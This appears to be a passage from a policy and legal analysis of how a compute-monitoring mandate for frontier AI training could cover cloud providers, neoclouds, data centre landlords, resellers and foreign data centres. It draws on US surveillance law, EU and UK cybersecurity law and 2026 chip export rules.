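The table shows how the wording of the 2021 order, without Commerce's broader interpretation, applies to the main ways of buying AI computing. The order names virtual machines and bare-metal servers, and the other answers are inferences from its text.

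| What the customer buys | Who controls the software | Infrastructure as a service? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Customer | Yes |
| Bare-metal servers | Customer | Yes |
| A whole cluster, leased for years | Customer | Yes, with some doubt if the customer also runs the hardware |
| A managed platform that runs the customer's training code | Shared | Probably |
| A managed service that trains on the customer's data with the provider's code | Provider | Probably not |
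| Access to a finished model | Provider | No |

Bare-metal servers are easy to classify but harder to monitor than virtual machines. The provider of a virtual machine runs the software that divides up the physical computer, and can use it to measure how hard the chips are working. A bare-metal customer may control everything installed on the machine. The provider still knows how many machines the customer has and for how long, and can usually measure their electricity use and switch them off. That is enough to keep records and halt a run, but may not be enough to tell training from inference.

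A long lease of a whole cluster is the arrangement most relevant to frontier training. The developer leasing the cluster clearly chooses the software, and the order does not exclude long contracts or services with only one customer. The arrangement is harder to classify if the developer's own staff also repair the machines and control access to them, because the company that owns the chips is then closer to a bank that financed the equipment than to a cloud operator. A statute could address this by covering whoever has administrative control, in this case the developer.

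Some managed platforms let customers upload their own training code, so customers are running software that is not predefined, even though the provider chooses the operating system. On others, customers supply only data and a few settings, and the provider's code does the training. Customers commonly use these services to adjust an existing model, which takes relatively little computing, but a provider could train a very large model for a customer this way, and the order's wording would probably miss it. The illustrative clause in the section on rewriting the carrier test would cover this case, because it applies to an operator that lets anyone, "including itself", run software of their choosing, and here the operator chooses the software.

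Access to a finished model is a less clear case than it was in 2021, because some chatbots now run a user's uploaded program on a small computer in the provider's data centre. Under a literal reading of the definition, the user is running software of their own choosing, not predefined software, on someone else's processor. This service has almost nothing to do with training, and adding a minimum amount of computing to the definition would exclude it.

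### Companies or products

Heim and colleagues reach a similar result by starting with the company instead of the product. They focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centres, not the individual buildings. This helps with record-keeping, because a company with 30 sites would count as one provider and could add up a developer's use across all of them. Like the table, they include some platforms and leave out access to ready-made models, though they add that the same methods could help if a government chose to regulate that access.

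Unlike the executive order's, their scope includes companies that use their computers only for themselves. A year earlier, Egan and Heim expected most compute providers to be cloud companies, and suggested that including in-house computing could be desirable but needed more research.

A statute that copied the phrase "own and operate data centers" could exclude neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rents much of its data centre space from other companies. Heim and colleagues also describe compute providers as firms that make computing resources available, which fits neoclouds better. A law should cover firms that operate the computers, whether or not they own the building.

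### When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud

CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to rent computing power from CoreWeave to make sure OpenAI would have enough. Two years later Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported a similar arrangement in which CoreWeave would supply computing power to Google's cloud business, which would sell it to OpenAI. In both cases the neocloud has the machines, the hyperscaler has the contract with the developer, and the developer does the training.

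Both companies are providers under the 2021 definition because each offers computing to a customer that can run its own software. But CoreWeave's customer is Microsoft or Google. If a law required each provider to identify its own customer, CoreWeave's record would list the hyperscaler but not OpenAI.

Administrative control gives a clearer answer, though the answer depends on how the companies divide the work. If the neocloud hands over bare machines and the hyperscaler installs its own cloud software, the hyperscaler allocates the chips and can suspend the developer. The neocloud is then much like a landlord, except that it may also be able to shut down individual machines. If the neocloud keeps running the cluster and the hyperscaler only passes on the capacity, the neocloud can suspend the work but may not know whose it is.

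Suppose a developer trains one model on 60,000 H100s, with 40,000 in a hyperscaler's buildings and 20,000 in a neocloud's. If the law required checks at 10²⁶ operations, the neocloud would have no reason to act when the run reached that total, because it would have recorded only a third of the operations. The hyperscaler could count all of them. If both companies reported the neocloud's 20,000 chips without naming the site, the government would count those chips twice and get a total of 80,000 instead of 60,000.

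The hyperscaler should therefore have to identify the run and keep the main record, because it knows the developer and can see the total. Whichever company controls the machines should have to halt the run. The other company should have to help, for instance by telling its partner which machines are involved. A statute could let the two companies divide the work by contract, as long as both remained liable if neither did it.

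Making the neocloud alone responsible would be simpler for inspectors, who could match its records to chips in a particular building. But the hyperscaler would then have to tell a supplier that also competes with it who its customers are. CoreWeave, for example, has sold capacity to OpenAI both directly and through Microsoft.

The November 2026 export rule accepts that drawback. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained that the rule reaches beyond the data centre's direct customer to cover computing supplied to a customer that trains models for a company in a restricted country. If a data centre won't provide information about its checks on customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. The government can defend such a strong incentive to disclose for a few restricted countries, but applying it to every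 large domestic lease would force neoclouds and hyperscalers to exchange customer lists that are mostly irrelevant to frontier training. Requiring the hyperscaler to identify only the customers whose use passes the threshold would reveal much less.

### An exemption for small neoclouds

The FCC covered all facilities-based broadband companies partly because criminals could otherwise move to the less regulated ones. That argument works well for broadband, where a suspect can change provider in a few days and any provider will do. But an AI developer that wants to avoid monitoring needs tens of thousands of closely networked chips, so it could not move to an exempt neocloud with 2,000.

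Exempting neoclouds as a class would be a mistake, as would exempting companies because their revenue is small relative to the hyperscalers'. CoreWeave's revenue was $1.9 billion in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Microsoft's, yet the company already ran a quarter of a million AI chips.

A floor on cluster size is better, but it can also leave out a large company. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave averaged fewer than 8,000 chips per data centre. If it had spread them evenly, none of its sites would have come near the 50,000 H100s needed for 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. No single site could then have hosted a frontier run, so exempting the company would have been reasonable unless it had linked sites to work on one job. The floor should therefore treat linked sites as one cluster, for the reasons given in the section on size thresholds.

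The cost of compliance also supports a floor. The $1 million assumed earlier for software and staff would be about 3 per cent of the price of a 1,000-chip cluster, enough to matter to a small neocloud competing on price. But exempt companies would appeal to customers who dislike monitoring, and the largest of them, just below the floor, would gain the most. This is the part of the FCC's argument that still applies, and it is a reason to set the floor well below the size of cluster that developers currently use for frontier training.

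Executive Order 13984 allowed Commerce to exempt providers that followed good security practices, whatever their size. That makes sense for a rule against hackers, because a provider that is good at stopping abuse already achieves much of what the identity checks are for. The same exemption would not work for a compute mandate, because good security does not produce a record of a training run. It would also favour the hyperscalers, which already spend heavily on security.

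National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reported that the November 2026 rule's threshold applies to the computing that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to a restricted company. The data centre's own size does not matter, so a neocloud with 1,000 H100s could need a licence if it rented them all to one Chinese company. The threshold is far too low for a frontier mandate, because 750 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation would take about seven years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Measuring computing per customer is still worth copying, since it would exempt a provider that had many chips but rented them out in small lots.

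A neocloud can also outgrow an exemption quickly. CoreWeave's power use rose by more than 60 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. If the duty began only when a large cluster opened, the neocloud would have to add monitoring tools while a customer was training on the cluster. A law could instead start the duty when the neocloud signs the contract for the chips, which would usually leave months to install the tools before the first training run.

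## Colocation facilities and data centre landlords

Many companies that own AI chips, including CoreWeave and Oracle, keep them in rented buildings. The landlord can usually cut the power, but what else a capability mandate could require of it depends mostly on the lease.

### Three kinds of lease

The tenant supplies the servers in all three common arrangements, which differ in who controls physical access and who runs the power and cooling.

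In shared colocation, many tenants put servers in the same building, each in its own cabinets or locked cage. The landlord runs the power, cooling and front desk, and usually keeps keys to the cages. Many landlords also sell a "remote hands" service, in which their staff restart a machine or swap a part when the tenant asks.

When one tenant leases a whole building, the landlord often runs the power and cooling, but the tenant decides who enters the server halls. In a powered shell, the landlord provides little more than walls, a roof, a grid connection and fibre routes. The tenant installs its own cooling, electrical equipment and backup generators, and the landlord may have no staff on site.

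The table gives typical terms, though individual leases can differ. A cross-connect is a cable the landlord runs from one tenant's equipment to another tenant's or a telecoms carrier's.

| Lease | Keys to the servers | Electricity readings | Deliveries and cross-connects | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared colocation | Landlord and tenant | For each cage or cabinet | Sees both | One tenant at a time |
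| Whole building | Tenant | For each hall | Sees deliveries and cables leaving the building | Hall by hall |
| Powered shell | Tenant | For the whole building, if at all | Sees little | Grid supply only, and the tenant's generators may take over |

### What a landlord can see and do

A landlord can estimate the size of a cluster from its electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 50,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, needs about 64 megawatts before cooling. The newer chips at Abilene, whose racks of 72 draw about 130 kilowatts, need about 36 megawatts to reach the same speed. A landlord that doesn't know which chips its tenant uses could therefore misjudge the cluster's speed by nearly a factor of two. Delivery records might show which chips the tenant uses, but a landlord has no reason to open its tenants'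 boxes.

The pattern of electricity use also gives a clue about what the chips are doing. Chips working on one training run tend to pause together, for instance while they save a copy of the model. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described swings of tens of megawatts when this happened. Chips answering customers' questions do not usually pause together. However, operators have good reasons to smooth out the swings because they strain the grid, and can do so with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work. A regulator could treat the swings as a reason to ask questions, but steady power use would not prove that no training was happening.

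Cross-connects, the cables that link cages, could be more useful. A developer trying to stay below a size threshold might rent ten cages in one building through ten subsidiaries. Each cage would look like a small cluster to anyone who checked only that tenant's records. But the cages would need very fast links between them to work on one run, and the landlord would normally have installed the cables.

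A landlord cannot see the software and may not know its tenant's customers, so the landlord of a neocloud could house a frontier training run without learning the developer's name.

Cutting the power would stop a training run, but the developer would lose all the work since it last saved the model. Admitting inspectors is legally difficult, even for a landlord with keys. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and the Court later extended the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement to business premises. A mandate could require the landlord to open the door, but the inspectors would still need the tenant's consent or some legal authority over the tenant.

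### A company that was not a communications provider

American surveillance law has produced a dispute over whether the government can compel help from a company that has the equipment but not the communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The government could direct an "electronic communication service provider" to provide all the information, facilities or assistance needed. A company had no obligation until it received a directive, so this was not a capability mandate.

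One company challenged its directive in court. It accepted that some of its services made it a provider but denied that another did. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed and narrowed the directive in its *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022). The government redacted most of the facts before releasing the opinion in August 2023, but the legal reasoning is readable.

The judge, Rudolph Contreras, first decided to examine each service separately, much as the FCC does under CALEA. The government relied on two of the four main categories then in the definition. One covered companies that give users the ability to send or receive communications. Contreras held that the disputed service did not do this, and cited cases in which courts had distinguished a communication service from a device or product, such as a mobile phone, that merely lets people use one.

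The other category was "any other communication service provider" with access to communications as they are transmitted or stored. The government read this as a catch-all. Contreras answered that a general phrase at the end of a list normally covers things similar to those already on it, so the company still had to provide some kind of communication service. He also held that the company lacked the necessary access to communications, although he accepted that "access" can mean being able to enter a system without ever having done so. He added that Congress had used much broader language in other surveillance laws when it wanted help from a wider group. The government had argued that it needed the company's help to obtain critical intelligence, and he told it to take that argument to Congress.

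The government appealed and lost in 2023, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*, a notice from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

The released opinion does not identify the type of business. NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, a criminal justice association's summary of a *New York Times* report, linked the later change in the law to a dispute over whether a data centre had to comply. ZwillGen, a law firm, inferred that the courts had excluded companies with access only to the equipment, a description that fits a colocation landlord. The government also did not argue, as it might have with an ordinary cloud company, that the company was a "remote computing service", the category for businesses that offer storage or processing to the public. This evidence suggests that the company was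 a colocation landlord, but the government has not confirmed it.

The old definition would have been a fairly good starting point for covering compute providers. Unlike CALEA, it covered public cloud companies. Contreras thought its catch-all would probably also cover a business that offered storage or processing only to particular types of customers. A neocloud with a few large contracts fits that description. The definition did not cover landlords that provided no communication service.

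### The 2024 amendment

In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications (U.S. Code, *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*). This category previously covered only a "communication service provider" with access to the communications themselves. Congress also added "custodian" to the employees and agents who can be made to help.

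The amendment exempts places that serve primarily as public accommodation (such as hotels), dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments. It does not exempt offices, warehouses or data centres.

Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data over a wire, so nearly every networked computer is equipment that "may be used" to carry one. A shared colocation company with keys to the cages is clearly covered. The landlord of a powered shell is a harder case, because renting out a building may not count as a service, and a landlord may not have access to a room that only the tenant can unlock. The wording is also easy to misread. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the new category in one passage as communication service providers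 with access to equipment, which would leave out the companies that Congress apparently wanted to add.

Critics objected that the category covered far more than data centres. ZwillGen had warned that similar wording in an earlier House bill appeared to cover business landlords and shared workspaces, and that the word "custodian" could even cover a cleaning company. Privacy advocates told the *Times* that the government could use the final version to turn service workers with access to office computers into spies. The four exceptions removed some of the most alarming examples, including hotels, but left most workplaces covered.

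The Justice Department answered in two letters to Senate leaders (Garland, 2024). It said the agencies still could not target anyone inside the United States, and it promised to use the new category only for the type of service in the court case, which an "extremely small" number of technology companies provided. It also promised to give Congress a classified list of those companies and to report every six months on how it used the definition. The department said the drafters had kept the wording vague to avoid alerting foreign adversaries to a sensitive technique.

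The objection was about who can be forced to help, so the limit on targets doesn't answer it. The promise to use the category narrowly does, but a later administration could drop that promise without changing the law. The Senate Intelligence Committee stated the same understanding in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) and said it would work on a narrower version. A court might consult that statement if the law's wording were in doubt, but could not use it to rewrite clear text.

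Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the committee, later conceded the problem with drafting a broad definition with exclusions, saying "you're never going to be able to figure out all the possible exceptions". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the remark and also that his committee unanimously approved a narrower version in 2024. The narrower version does not appear to have become law, because members of Congress were still trying to undo the wider definition in April 2026. One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have made the wider definition expire.

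After two short extensions, Title VII of FISA, which includes Section 702, lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had voted to renew the programme until 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill, by 47 votes to 52. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explained that existing directives stay in force under the old rules until they expire. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In late November, Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported that lawmakers were still arguing about whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill, and that court approval for the collection was due to run out on 17 March 2027.

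A compute mandate could name data centres and set a minimum size for them, because nobody needs to hide that frontier training takes place there. Secrecy, by contrast, shaped the 2024 wording. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, thought congressional leaders were unlikely to accept a text that named data centres while the provision's purpose remained classified. A compute law could also write any limits into the statute instead of leaving them to a letter.

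### Laws that name data centres

The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022), which sets cybersecurity duties for important industries, covers data centre service providers. It defines their service as structures dedicated to housing, connecting and operating computer equipment, together with the facilities for power distribution and environmental control. Cloud companies are a separate category, so a landlord and its tenant can each have duties for their own part of the same site. The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, regardless of the building's size.

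NIS2's recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The directive's definition of a data centre service may also not cover the landlord of a powered shell, who doesn't supply the power distribution or cooling. If a developer leased a shell and trained its own models there, NIS2 might not cover anyone at the site as a data centre provider, although it could cover the developer for another part of its business.

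As introduced in November 2025, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets its threshold by the size of the site instead of the company. It would cover data centres with a rated IT load (the electricity available for computers, excluding cooling) of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for itself. One megawatt is enough to run fewer than 800 chips in H100 servers, and 10 megawatts is enough for fewer than 8,000.

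The British thresholds are low because even a 1-megawatt building may host systems that a hospital depends on, and the government wants the operator to protect it and report serious incidents. A compute mandate would need a threshold tens of times higher, since 800 H100s could not complete a frontier run in any practical time. The bill's method is still worth copying. An inspector can check a site's electrical rating without knowing anything about the tenant's business, and the separate threshold for in-house sites keeps large ones covered.

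These duties suit landlords because they concern the landlord's own building. They do not require a landlord to find out what its tenants are computing, so neither law is a precedent for making landlords identify training runs.

### One building, three rules

Suppose a neocloud leases a whole building and fills it with 50,000 H100s. It rents 40,000 to a developer for one training run and the other 10,000 to smaller customers. The landlord runs the power and cooling. The mandate imposes duties to identify, record and halt large runs.

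If the law covered only the landlord, the landlord could comply with the order to halt but not with the rest. To identify the run, it would have to make access to the neocloud's systems a condition of the lease, and would then hold sensitive information about companies it has no dealings with. The FCC left pay telephone operators out of CALEA partly because they lacked the means to carry out a wiretap, and the same reasoning applies here. Cutting the power would also idle the chips of smaller customers that the order had nothing to do with, at a cost of $20,000 an hour if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

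If the law covered only the tenant, the neocloud could perform all three duties, and could suspend the developer without interrupting its other customers. The government would, however, depend entirely on one company, which might ignore the order or misreport its chips. That risk is greater when the tenant trains its own models. A court might still order the landlord to help, since in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to assist an investigation. But the landlord would be unprepared and might be sued by its tenant.

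The third rule would give the neocloud all three duties and the landlord a much shorter list. The landlord would keep its leases, electricity readings and cross-connect records, admit inspectors with legal authority to enter, and cut the power if the tenant failed to act and a court then ordered the shutoff. The FCC had a similar reason for covering two companies on the same internet call, since each held information or control that the other lacked. Landlords already keep most of these records for billing, so the extra cost should be small.

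The third rule works best if the statute makes the tenant responsible first. Otherwise each company could wait for the other. The law would also need to protect a landlord that obeys an order from lawsuits by its tenants. The surveillance statute's chapter protecting people who assist the government already lists a "landlord" among them.

The government should not be able to operate a landlord's power switch remotely. CALEA requires a carrier's own staff to take part in interceptions on its premises, and a compute law could similarly require one of the landlord's employees to check the order and disconnect the circuits by hand. That would take longer, but an intruder who broke into the government's systems could not use them to switch off a data centre.

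A landlord also needs to know when the duty applies, but it can't count its tenant's chips. The law could set a threshold for the electricity supplied to a single tenant, such as 30 megawatts, just below the 36 megawatts that the newer chips need to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. The landlord would report any tenant above the threshold, and the agency could compare the reports with the clusters that tenants had declared. Some reports would concern web hosting or other ordinary computing, but the agency could identify these by asking the tenant. The threshold would have to fall as chips became more efficient.

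The landlord of a powered shell might have only the lease to report, because the tenant holds the keys and owns the generators. The electricity company would then be a better source for meter readings, and halting computation would require the tenant to act or officials to enter the building.

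## Resellers, marketplaces and foreign data centres

A developer may rent computing power through a reseller, or through a marketplace that matches owners of spare chips with renters, rather than directly from the company that operates the machines. When a reseller is involved, the operator may know only the reseller, while the reseller knows the developer but may be unable to measure what the machines are doing. If one reseller buys from another, there is one more company between the operator and the developer.

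Under CALEA, a telephone reseller is responsible only for its own facilities, and the FCC left responsibility for the rest to the carrier whose service it resells. That split worked because both companies identified the customer's line by the same telephone number. A wiretap order specified a number, the reseller could say who held it, and the carrier could isolate its calls without knowing the customer's name.

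Computing has no equivalent of the telephone number. A reseller may hold a single account with the operator, divide it among forty customers and move them between machines from day to day. The operator sees one large customer and may not be able to tell whether 20,000 chips are working on one model or on hundreds of small jobs. Police tapping a telephone already have a suspect, whereas an agency enforcing a compute mandate is trying to find out whether a large run exists and whose it is. Under CALEA's rule, a reseller with no machines would have almost nothing to do, although it might be the only company that could name the developer.

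A marketplace company usually knows more than either, because it takes the customer's order and payment and assigns the machines. If a customer combined chips from several owners through one marketplace, only the marketplace might see the whole job. However, it may not have administrative control of the machines, so a law would have to name marketplaces, or let an agency add them, to cover it. Some networks pool chips with no company in charge, which is a separate problem.

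### Who should identify the customer?

The law could make the operator find out who the end user is. This suits inspectors, because large clusters are few and hard to move. The export rule of November 2026 partly works this way, since it covers restricted companies further down the chain from a data centre's direct customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explained that the rule applies even when the direct customer only provides models to a restricted company. Operators may therefore need to know what their customers' customers are doing, and the law firm warned that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

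According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a supplier that does not need a licence to warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one, and that whoever makes the change must obtain it. A compute mandate could require a similar notice, so that a company buying capacity to resell could not claim ignorance of its obligations.

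However, the operator can pass on only what the reseller tells it, and the reseller would have to show its customer list to a competitor, as would a hyperscaler renting from a neocloud.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have relied on foreign resellers to identify their own customers. A foreign reseller meant a foreign person who opens an account with an American cloud company to resell its service. The American company would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller kept a written customer identification programme, give Commerce a copy on request, and cut off any reseller that failed to fix serious problems. Resellers would also have reported foreign customers' large training runs to the American company, which would have passed the reports to Commerce.

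This arrangement made sense because Commerce cannot easily inspect a reseller in another country, but it can regulate the American company that supplies it. An American reseller would have counted as a provider itself. The weakness is that the supplier earns money from every reseller it is supposed to police. The terms also lost legal support when President Biden's AI order ended, and Congress would need to extend them to American customers if it adapted them for frontier training.

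A third approach would make the operator and the reseller jointly responsible. If the operator were liable for every false statement by a reseller, however carefully it had checked, it would probably stop dealing with small resellers. The export rule is milder. It presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use when a data centre won't explain its customer checks. To protect itself, the supplier has to ask questions and resolve the doubt before the sale.

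A compute mandate could divide the work in a similar way. The reseller would identify large customers and tell the operator how much each had used, while the operator tracked total use and kept the ability to halt the machines. Any use the reseller did not account for would count as a single customer's. Suppose a reseller rents 30,000 H100s and accounts for only 6,000 of them. The operator would treat the other 24,000 as one customer's, and would have to begin its checks if the threshold were 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A reseller with hundreds of small customers could avoid this by certifying, without naming them, that none was above a certain size. The law would need a serious penalty for false certificates, since the operator could rarely disprove one.

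### One customer, three providers

A customer can also rent directly from several operators, each of which knows who the customer is. Suppose again that the law requires checks on any customer that uses 10²⁶ operations within 90 days, and that one developer rents from three unrelated companies. The table uses the assumptions from the section on size thresholds (H100 chips, 8-bit arithmetic, 30 per cent utilisation).

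| Provider | H100s rented | Operations in 90 days | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 70% |
| B | 12,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 56% |
| C | 9,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 42% |
| All three | 36,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 168% |

The developer looks like a large, ordinary customer to each provider and never triggers the checks. Provider C would bill it about $39 million for the quarter at $2 per chip-hour. None of the three has broken any rule or has a reason to ask what the developer rents elsewhere, and as competitors they are unlikely to share that information.

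The export rule does not solve this problem. It adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster described as sites that share work over a network, so data centres run by three companies on separate networks would not ordinarily be linked. Even within one network, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found it unclear whether the operator must add together the computing used by separate restricted customers.

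With a shared register, each provider would report its large customers and their use, and an agency would match the reports and add up each customer's total. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the threshold for checks, because otherwise none of the three companies would report anything. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would cover customers renting about 2,100 H100s continuously, at about $9 million a quarter. All three providers would then report the developer, and the agency would see that the developer's total was above the threshold for checks.

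That total would not prove that the developer had trained a large model, because the developer might have run three unrelated projects or used most of the chips to answer its users' questions. The agency could use the register to find out whom to ask. The register would also need to record parent companies, since a developer's subsidiaries may rent under their own names for ordinary reasons.

Timing is a problem too. The developer's 36,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 54 days, so an agency that received quarterly reports could learn of the run more than a month late. If the developer had to tell each provider at the start that it expected its total use across all suppliers to pass the threshold, all three could begin their checks at once. The developer could lie, but the register would make a false declaration fairly easy to find.

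With a government register, competing providers would also not have to share customer lists. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate against evasion, and recommended that the government publish guidance on how they could share information without breaking antitrust law. Providers may also want legal protection before they report a customer. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) described the Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Voluntary reports would not fill the register, because no provider in this example has reason to suspect misuse.

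The government already collects similar information for one class of exports. In January 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users based in or owned from China and several other countries. A register for frontier training would hold far more sensitive information, including how much computing each leading developer uses, and would need correspondingly strong security.

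### Renting chips abroad

Most of the evidence about these chains comes from American export controls, and the legal position of the companies involved was often unclear. In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly address whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. BIS now says the rule has prohibited such rentals since 2023. Morrison Foerster called the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

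The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an American server company with a Chinese shareholder had sold machines containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, which was to provide the computing power to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American export rules. Each company knew its own customer, and the arrangement was not clearly illegal.

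NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Trump administration had also accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. It cited reports that Moonshot had sought access in Europe too. The article gave no response from Moonshot and no details of the contracts, so it does not show whether a reseller was involved.

Other evidence is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentioned that Nvidia's B300 chips had turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used. This does not show how they got there or who was renting them. NDTV Profit cited a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent after American controls began. Chips billed to Singapore may be elsewhere, so the rise could reflect rental, smuggling, or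 multinational companies paying through their Singapore offices.

The reported clusters also vary in how much they matter for frontier training. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips ran at the speed implied for Abilene's, they would have more than seven times the computing power that now requires an export licence, but they would need about eleven months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at 30 per cent utilisation. Cases like this are good evidence that chains of contracts hide the end user, but they do little to show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

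Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reported, citing CNBC, that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Reuters could not immediately verify CNBC's report of the warnings to buyers, according to its article *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). Tom's Hardware described the limit slightly differently, as a requirement that 51 per cent of a data centre's business come from non-Chinese companies. The threshold resembles one in the chip licence requirement, which WilmerHale noted already applies when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing.

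The November rule's fixed amount is a better way to define frontier use than a percentage, since 40 per cent of a 100,000-chip site is a much larger cluster than all of a 5,000-chip site. Nvidia has announced that certain foreign cloud companies must use its technology for tracking chips' locations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking could help find smuggled chips, but a chip that stays in its registered building can still serve an unknown customer.

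Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to computing through the cloud because they thought it would cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. They also argued that an exporting country cannot take back a chip once it has gone abroad, whereas a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time and knows how much computing the customer has used. That argument holds only if the cloud company knows who the customer is.

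### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS had supported a bill to give it clearer power over rentals. The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to access an item under American export jurisdiction from another location. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", and the Commerce Secretary must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition would cover a developer in Beijing whether the chips were in Texas or Malaysia, but not an American developer.

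The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can license under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Several amendments also mention providing the access, so Commerce could penalise the data centre as well as the customer. The bill sets no minimum amount of computing and does not require providers to build anything. Its definition of remote access includes negligent access, but the bill expressly does not lower the standard of proof for criminal liability.

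The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate banking committee. It was still not law in early December. The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach a group of chip proposals to the annual defence bill. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

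The November rule went ahead without a change in the law. WilmerHale questioned whether BIS has the statutory power to impose every part of the rule, since the bureau had supported the bill, apparently believing it needed such a change. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) regulates exports and transfers of chips, which the 2018 law covers, and treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the foreign country. A court might accept this for a data centre that buys new chips but doubt it for one that only signs a new customer.

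Even if the bill passed, it would not authorise a frontier training mandate, because Commerce could control only foreign customers. OpenAI or Meta could still rent any amount of computing without being covered by the bill.

### How far a mandate can reach

A compute mandate could easily cover clusters inside the United States regardless of who owns them, much as the 2021 order on cloud customers covers foreign-owned providers there. To cover clusters abroad, Congress would have to make that intention clear in the statute, because courts presume that federal laws apply only within the country.

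**American companies operating abroad.** Congress can regulate a company organised in the United States even when its machines are elsewhere. A duty to keep records would be the easiest to enforce. Since 2018, federal law has required communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over records they control, even those stored in another country. A duty to halt a run would be harder to enforce, because the operator's local staff would have to carry it out and the host government might object or forbid it.

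**Foreign subsidiaries.** Hyperscalers often run overseas data centres through locally incorporated companies. The 2021 order included foreign branches of American companies but not separate foreign subsidiaries, so a mandate that copied its wording could miss those data centres. Congress could instead make parent companies responsible for the subsidiaries they control, as it did for Iran sanctions in 2012. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that the chip export licence requirement already applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, and a mandate could treat subsidiaries of American companies the same way.

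The November rule exempts American-owned companies from one requirement but not another. Its new licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. But WilmerHale noted that the rule on remote access has no exception for overseas data centres run by American companies. A compute mandate should not have one either, because being American does not help a landlord or cloud company know its end users.

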